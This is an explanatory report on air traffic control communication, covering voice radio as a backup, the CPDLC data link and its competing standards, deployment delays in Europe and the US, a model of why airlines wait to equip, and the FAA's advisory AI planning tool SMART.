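Voice radio adds resilience as a manual backup that people use all day, so their skill with it decays little. The controllers and pilots in those recordings made about 380 transmissions an hour. When part of the American network failed in November 2026, nobody had to remember how to use the radio frequencies that still worked. A crew can also talk directly to another aircraft without a ground network, and pass on a message for a controller who can't be heard.

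Voice is not a fully independent backup, because the November failure took out some radio frequencies along with the radar. Daily radio use also maintains only the skill of talking. If software chose the solutions and then failed, the radio would still work, but controllers might struggle to decide what to tell pilots.

Speech software would also add a shared cause of failure, because one unfamiliar accent or unusual phrase could lead to the same error in every aircraft that used the same model.

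The case for moving messages off the radio, for instance to a data link, is strongest for handoffs, which are frequent and predictable. Without any handoffs, each controller in the Kansas City sample would still have made about 70 transmissions an hour, which is ample practice. The case is much weaker for unusual requests, which take up little of the channel and are the hardest for software to anticipate.

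## The cost of agreeing machine-readable protocols

Moving handoffs and other routine messages off voice radio requires a protocol, an agreed set of messages that computers at both ends can send and interpret. Unlike a spoken clearance, a text clearance works only if the aircraft and the control center have compatible equipment and give each message the same meaning. Airlines, manufacturers and governments have worked on that agreement for decades, and it is still incomplete.

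### How a clearance travels by data link

The main data link for air traffic control, controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), carries text between the cockpit and the controller's screen. Once the crew logs on to a control center, the aircraft's equipment rejects instructions from any other center until the first one hands the flight over.

A controller clears a flight to climb by picking a standard message, filling in the altitude and sending it. The text appears on a cockpit display, and the pilot chooses a reply. The FAA's *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, part of the US controllers' rulebook, defines the main replies. WILCO means the pilot understands the instruction and will comply, UNABLE means the pilot can't comply, and STANDBY means an answer will follow shortly. Pilots can also start an exchange, for example to ask to go around a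 storm.

A WILCO reply replaces the spoken readback. Pilots can't mishear a written instruction and can reread it, but the reply confirms only that someone selected it. The crew may still have entered the wrong altitude into the autopilot. The FAA's system therefore also checks the altitude that a crew reports on reaching a new sector. If it doesn't match the assigned altitude, the controller has to resolve the difference by voice.

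The main limitation of data link is slow replies. They can take several minutes, whereas people usually answer the radio within seconds, according to SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, more than three times the minimum sideways gap between aircraft at cruising altitude. The FAA tells controllers not to send urgent clearances by data link unless voice is not feasible. Controllers mostly use it for handoffs, new transponder codes, answers to pilots' requests, and changes of altitude, speed or route that can wait. Crews in US high-altitude airspace can choose whether to use data link, according to the Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025).

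A controller can hand off an aircraft by texting the crew to switch to the next frequency and listen without calling in. If half the aircraft in a sector like those in the Kansas City recordings were handed off this way, the controller would make about 30 percent fewer transmissions. If one in ten were, the reduction would be 6 percent, which a busy controller might hardly notice.

### Two incompatible message sets

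Two versions of CPDLC emerged in parallel. Boeing and Airbus developed the first, FANS 1/A, in the 1990s for flights over oceans, where aircraft are out of range of ordinary radio. It sends messages, often by satellite, over a network that airlines already had. Governments meanwhile worked through ICAO on a standard for a new network, the Aeronautical Telecommunication Network (ATN). Europe chose ATN for its busy land airspace, while the United States chose FANS 1/A, which many long-haul aircraft already carried.

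An aircraft that flies in both places may need both versions. Its operator lists them in the flight plan, using the code J1 for the European version and J2 to J7 for varieties of FANS.

The versions also allow different replies. Under ICAO's message set, controllers are expected to answer most emergency messages, but FANS 1/A does not provide for an answer, so a controller who receives a MAYDAY by text has to acknowledge it some other way. FANS 1/A crews also can't reply UNABLE to some messages that need only an acknowledgment. These differences are small, but someone had to find each one, write a workaround and teach it to controllers.

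### Eleven years to a European deadline

The European Commission adopted its data link rule in January 2009. It originally took effect in 2013, and aircraft had until February 2015 to comply. But when control centers and airlines began using the link, it kept disconnecting. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/310* (2015), EASA's investigators found no single fault that explained the disconnections, but the whole network shared one radio frequency, and interference made matters worse. Some centers accepted only aircraft with particular avionics. EASA advised crews to return to voice when the link dropped often, because the failures added to pilots' and controllers' workload and could confuse them.

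The Commission moved the start of the rule to February 2018 and the deadline for aircraft to February 2020, eleven years after the rule's adoption. The two-year gap was meant to ensure that the ground network worked before airlines had to have the equipment.

The deadline still did not apply to many aircraft. EASA's *Entry into force of Airspace Requirement on Data Link Operations* lists exemptions for aircraft that first received their certificates before 1995, most small aircraft, government aircraft, and those fitted with FANS 1/A before 2018. A 2023 regulation replaced the original and kept the requirement for most flights above about 28,500 feet.

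### The American program

Nextgov's *IG slams FAA data link costs, sked* (1999) reported that the FAA had spent $420 million on data link and expected to spend $645 million more through 2015. The estimate covered only the FAA's own costs for high-altitude centers. Auditors warned that the agency would need a strong business case to persuade airlines to buy the equipment.

The current program, Data Comm, began service in 2016, according to the FAA's *NextGen Final Report* (2025). It started with towers, which use it to text departure clearances to aircraft before they taxi. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Inspector General Slams FAA Deployment of NextGen* reports that auditors at one point expected it to finish several years early. But the FAA missed its September 2021 target for starting service at 20 high-altitude centers, and GAO found eight still unfinished in August 2023. The FAA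 blamed much of the delay on the pandemic.

Data Comm was part of NextGen, a wider modernization of US air traffic control. According to GAO, the FAA reported spending just over $14 billion on NextGen through fiscal 2022 and projected a total of at least $35 billion for government and industry. Those figures cover satellite tracking and new controller software, among other things, so they are only an upper limit on the cost of data link. By late 2024, NextGen had delivered only 16 percent of its promised benefits, according to the inspector general's findings reported in Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*.

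The FAA also dropped a planned two-way link between two of its own systems, its new flight-data software for towers and the equipment that texts clearances to crews. The DOT Office of Inspector General asked for a cost-benefit analysis of restoring it.

### A new flight plan

The flight plan format is also changing slowly. Airlines still file flight plans as text messages with fixed fields, where controllers can see an aircraft's equipment from codes such as J1. ICAO last overhauled the form in 2012, partly to add codes for newer equipment.

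The planned replacement is FF-ICE (Flight and Flow Information for a Collaborative Environment). It would let an airline send a detailed prediction of the aircraft's path, with an altitude and time at each point, and adjust it with air traffic authorities before departure. ICAO plans to retire the current format in 2034. Until then, many authorities will have to handle both formats, and each translation between them could introduce an error like the one in 2023, when a duplicate waypoint code stopped Britain's processors.

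### Where the money and time go

Much of the cost of a new protocol falls outside the equipment itself.

| Cost | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Giving each message one meaning and a list of valid replies | The different rules for answering a MAYDAY |
| Certifying equipment | Showing that each type works with every ground system | European centers that accepted only some avionics |
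| Refitting old aircraft | Buying and installing equipment, with the aircraft out of service | European exemptions where the engineering would cost too much |
| Training | Teaching crews and controllers when to accept, refuse or switch to voice | Special phrases for announcing a data link failure |
| Running two systems | Keeping radios and controllers ready to take over | The US requirement for a voice backup |
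| Coordinating states | Agreeing on dates, networks and exemptions | The regulation that postponed Europe's deadline |

The cost of the voice backup is the least likely to go away. The FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* requires a backup whenever data link is in use, so data link can save controllers time without saving the cost of the radio network. The airlines' share of the cost is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the FAA's budget. Even with substantial subsidies, the European Commission exempted aircraft that would have been disproportionately expensive to modify (European Commission, 2020).

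### Why airlines wait for one another

A simple model shows how a useful protocol can fail to spread. Suppose that equipping an aircraft costs c, and that over its remaining life the equipment brings a benefit of b times s, where s is the share of aircraft already equipped. The benefit grows with s because controllers' workload and radio congestion fall only as more aircraft switch to text. An airline that considers only the current share will buy when:

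b × s > c, or s > c/b

If c is $100,000 and b is $400,000, which are invented figures, the threshold is 25 percent. When 10 percent of aircraft have the equipment, the next airline would pay $100,000 per aircraft for a benefit of $40,000, so it waits. Other airlines do the same, and the share stays at 10 percent. If the share were 30 percent, the benefit would be $120,000, and each purchase would make the next more attractive until the whole fleet had the equipment. In a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, full adoption would leave airlines $3 billion better off than no adoption, but an early adopter loses money unless others follow.

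The threshold shifts with the circumstances:

| Invented case | Cost | Benefit if everyone has it | Share needed before airlines buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100,000 | $400,000 | 25% |
| Government pays half the cost | $50,000 | $400,000 | 12.5% |
| Only 12 of 20 control centers offer the service | $100,000 | $240,000 | 42% |
| Aircraft will retire in 5 years instead of 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% |
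| Equipment also brings $40,000 of benefit by itself | $60,000 after that benefit | $400,000 | 15% |

The third row is close to the American situation in August 2023, when 12 of the 20 centers had finished. An unfinished ground network gives airlines more reason to wait, which gives the authorities less reason to hurry. The fourth row explains why Europe exempted some old aircraft. The last row may explain why towers were a good place for the FAA to start, since a crew can receive its departure clearance by text even if few other aircraft can.

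A mandate gets past the threshold by legally requiring airlines to equip. In the starting example, an airline loses money if it complies alone but gains $300,000 per aircraft if everyone does, so it might welcome a mandate that it expects regulators to enforce. Postponement weakens that expectation. When Europe postponed its 2015 deadline by five years, some airlines had already paid for equipment that others could now put off buying, which gave every airline a reason to delay preparing for the next deadline. The Commission recognized the problem, and its postponement allowed lower air traffic charges or favorable takeoff slots for airlines that had equipped early.

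A subsidy can be temporary. If the share starts at 10 percent, the government could pay each new buyer just enough to break even, starting at $60,000 and falling to nothing once the share reaches 25 percent. In the fleet of 10,000, this would mean about 1,500 payments averaging $30,000, or $45 million in total. Owners of the remaining 7,500 aircraft would then buy without a subsidy.

Real airlines are less shortsighted than the ones in this model. They may buy early if they expect others to follow, and an airline that flies a third of the traffic in a region could cross the threshold by itself. The model's more serious weakness is that nobody knows b in advance. If b were $80,000, a mandate would cost airlines $20,000 per aircraft even after everyone had complied. NextGen's 16 percent shows that official estimates of b can be far too high.

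### SMART, a tool that needs no new equipment in aircraft

The FAA's newest planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), avoids most of these costs because it uses data that the agency and airlines already have. The FAA put it into limited use around Washington on September 21, 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). An AI system uses them to predict congestion hours or days ahead and recommend changes to schedules and routes.

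People pass along each of SMART's recommendations. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review the system's analysis and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia, which forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. SMART does not control aircraft or issue clearances, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Most of the aims in the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, concern what happens before takeoff, such as agreeing on routes and departure times.

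Air Space Intelligence supplies the SMART software under a 12-year contract worth $875 million, or about $73 million a year. The contract also pays for a new system to run the command center, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), so SMART alone should cost less.

On November 10, fifty days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 high-altitude centers. Data link took far longer to reach fewer of them. SMART could spread faster mostly because its advice goes to people on the ground, who can pass it on through existing channels, so the FAA did not have to wait for airlines to refit aircraft or for other countries to agree.

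Speed is also the critics' main complaint. On October 9, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had answered questions about testing, training and oversight. They asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if its advice contributed to an accident (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). They also asked about the FAA's planned 90-day evaluation, which could not have finished before the expansion. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

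Days before SMART's launch, airlines still didn't know whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report retold in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), although their trade association had publicly supported the program in June. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that some critics argued SMART would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems. Don Beyer, a skeptical congressman, said that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

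The early results are modest. In its first seven weeks, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These are the FAA's own figures, and they cover only the rerouted flights, so they leave out any delays the rerouting caused to other flights.

A bad recommendation should normally cause a delay rather than a collision, because controllers still separate the traffic. The larger safety question arises if SMART succeeds and makes room for more airlines, cargo flights and air taxis in the same airspace, as the FAA hopes. Edwards and Lee warn in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a review of research for NASA, that controllers may be unable to handle such traffic by hand if the automation fails. Capping traffic would prevent this but give up some of the extra capacity.

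### Europe's plan for 2045

Europe's long-term plan goes much further than SMART. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, from the partnership that coordinates European air traffic research, sets three dates:

| Year | Automation level | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | Control traffic much as now, with more AI in supporting tools |
| 2035 | 2 | Review a solution that the software proposes, improve it if necessary and make the final decision |
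| 2045 | 4, in some phases of flight | Supervise software that operates by itself |

By 2045, machines would exchange most routine messages directly, so voice would no longer be the main means of communication. Speech recognition appears in the 2035 step, where it could help software follow the radio before every aircraft has a data link.

Level 4 is still supervised automation, although the roadmap calls some of these operations "fully automated". If the software detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, it suggests returning to level 3 or lower, where a person takes back some of the work. This works only if the software recognizes its limits in time and the controller can still do the job. Surprises of the kind Woods studied threaten the first condition, and skill decay threatens the second.

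The second condition could be hard to meet. Under the roadmap, controllers would cover larger areas and qualify on the system instead of on particular sectors. They would know less about local traffic and weather when they had to take over, and would have had much less practice giving instructions by voice. The plan includes a commitment to training that preserves the necessary skills, and twenty years is long enough to find out how much practice that takes.

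Voice may also lack the capacity to serve as a backup. Suppose that data link allowed a sector like those in the Kansas City recordings to handle 50 percent more traffic, and then failed. With the same pattern of calls, the radio channel would be in use about 53 percent of the time on average, up from 35 percent, and 96 percent in the busiest hour, up from 64 percent. Controllers would also have to announce the failure by radio and settle every unfinished text exchange with each crew. Pilots and controllers would constantly talk over one another when they most needed to be heard. Voice is therefore an adequate backup only if traffic stays within what the radio can carry or managers can reduce it quickly.

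### Has slow agreement made flying safer?

People who think agreeing protocols takes too long can point to errors that text messages would have prevented. US pilots' readback errors were about as common in 2016 as in 1993. At Tenerife, a departure clearance sent by text at the gate would have removed the ambiguous exchange on the runway. Some European systems can text every equipped aircraft on a frequency to ask crews to check whether their microphone is blocking it, which helps when nobody can get through by voice.

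Agreeing the protocols faster would have helped less with the most urgent messages. With only seconds left, the Washington controller would still have used voice to tell the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. Without the delay, there would probably have been fewer routine errors and more capacity, but only a small effect on fatal accidents.

Defenders of the slow process can point to Europe's disconnections. If the Commission had enforced the 2015 deadline, many more aircraft would have joined a network that was already failing on its single frequency. Postponing the deadline gave engineers time to work on the bad design before it became compulsory.

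But negotiators had not found that fault. Governments had agreed on the standard and written it into law years earlier, and the fault appeared only when crews and controllers used the system. It was caught because the system came into use gradually, with voice still available and regulators willing to move a deadline. An authority can introduce a system this way without spending a decade on the agreement. Slow negotiation also somewhat harmed the design, because airlines bought FANS 1/A while governments were still working on its successor, and the two versions now have to coexist. On this evidence, it has been worth waiting to make a system compulsory, but delaying trials has done more harm than good.

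SMART's expansion shows the opposite risk, of moving too quickly. A quick trial is more acceptable for a system that gives advice about schedules than for one that sends clearances, but by expanding SMART before the 90 days were over, the FAA gave up a chance to compare centers that used it with centers that didn't.

### When everyone uses the same format

A common format makes it easier for one fault to spread. The flight plan that disabled Britain's processors in 2023 also went to other countries on the route, but only the British software failed on it. If all those countries had used the same software to read the same format, one plan could have stopped flight planning across much of Europe within minutes.

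Countries can share a format without sharing software, but buying a proven program is cheaper than writing and certifying another, which pushes them toward sharing both. Even separately written programs inherit any mistake in the standard. A shared network raises a similar problem for security. AIN's *DOT IG Raises Flag on DataComm Security Plan Delays* (2018) reported that the inspector general found the FAA was identifying weaknesses in Data Comm but not fixing them promptly, and called for better plans to limit the effects of losing the service.

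Designers can limit the damage as Britain's review panel wanted, by making each receiver set aside any message it can't process and carry on with the rest. CPDLC already needs something like this, because aircraft and ground systems don't all support the same messages. SKYbrary says that handling unsupported messages properly, such as by replying with an error, is an essential part of developing the system.
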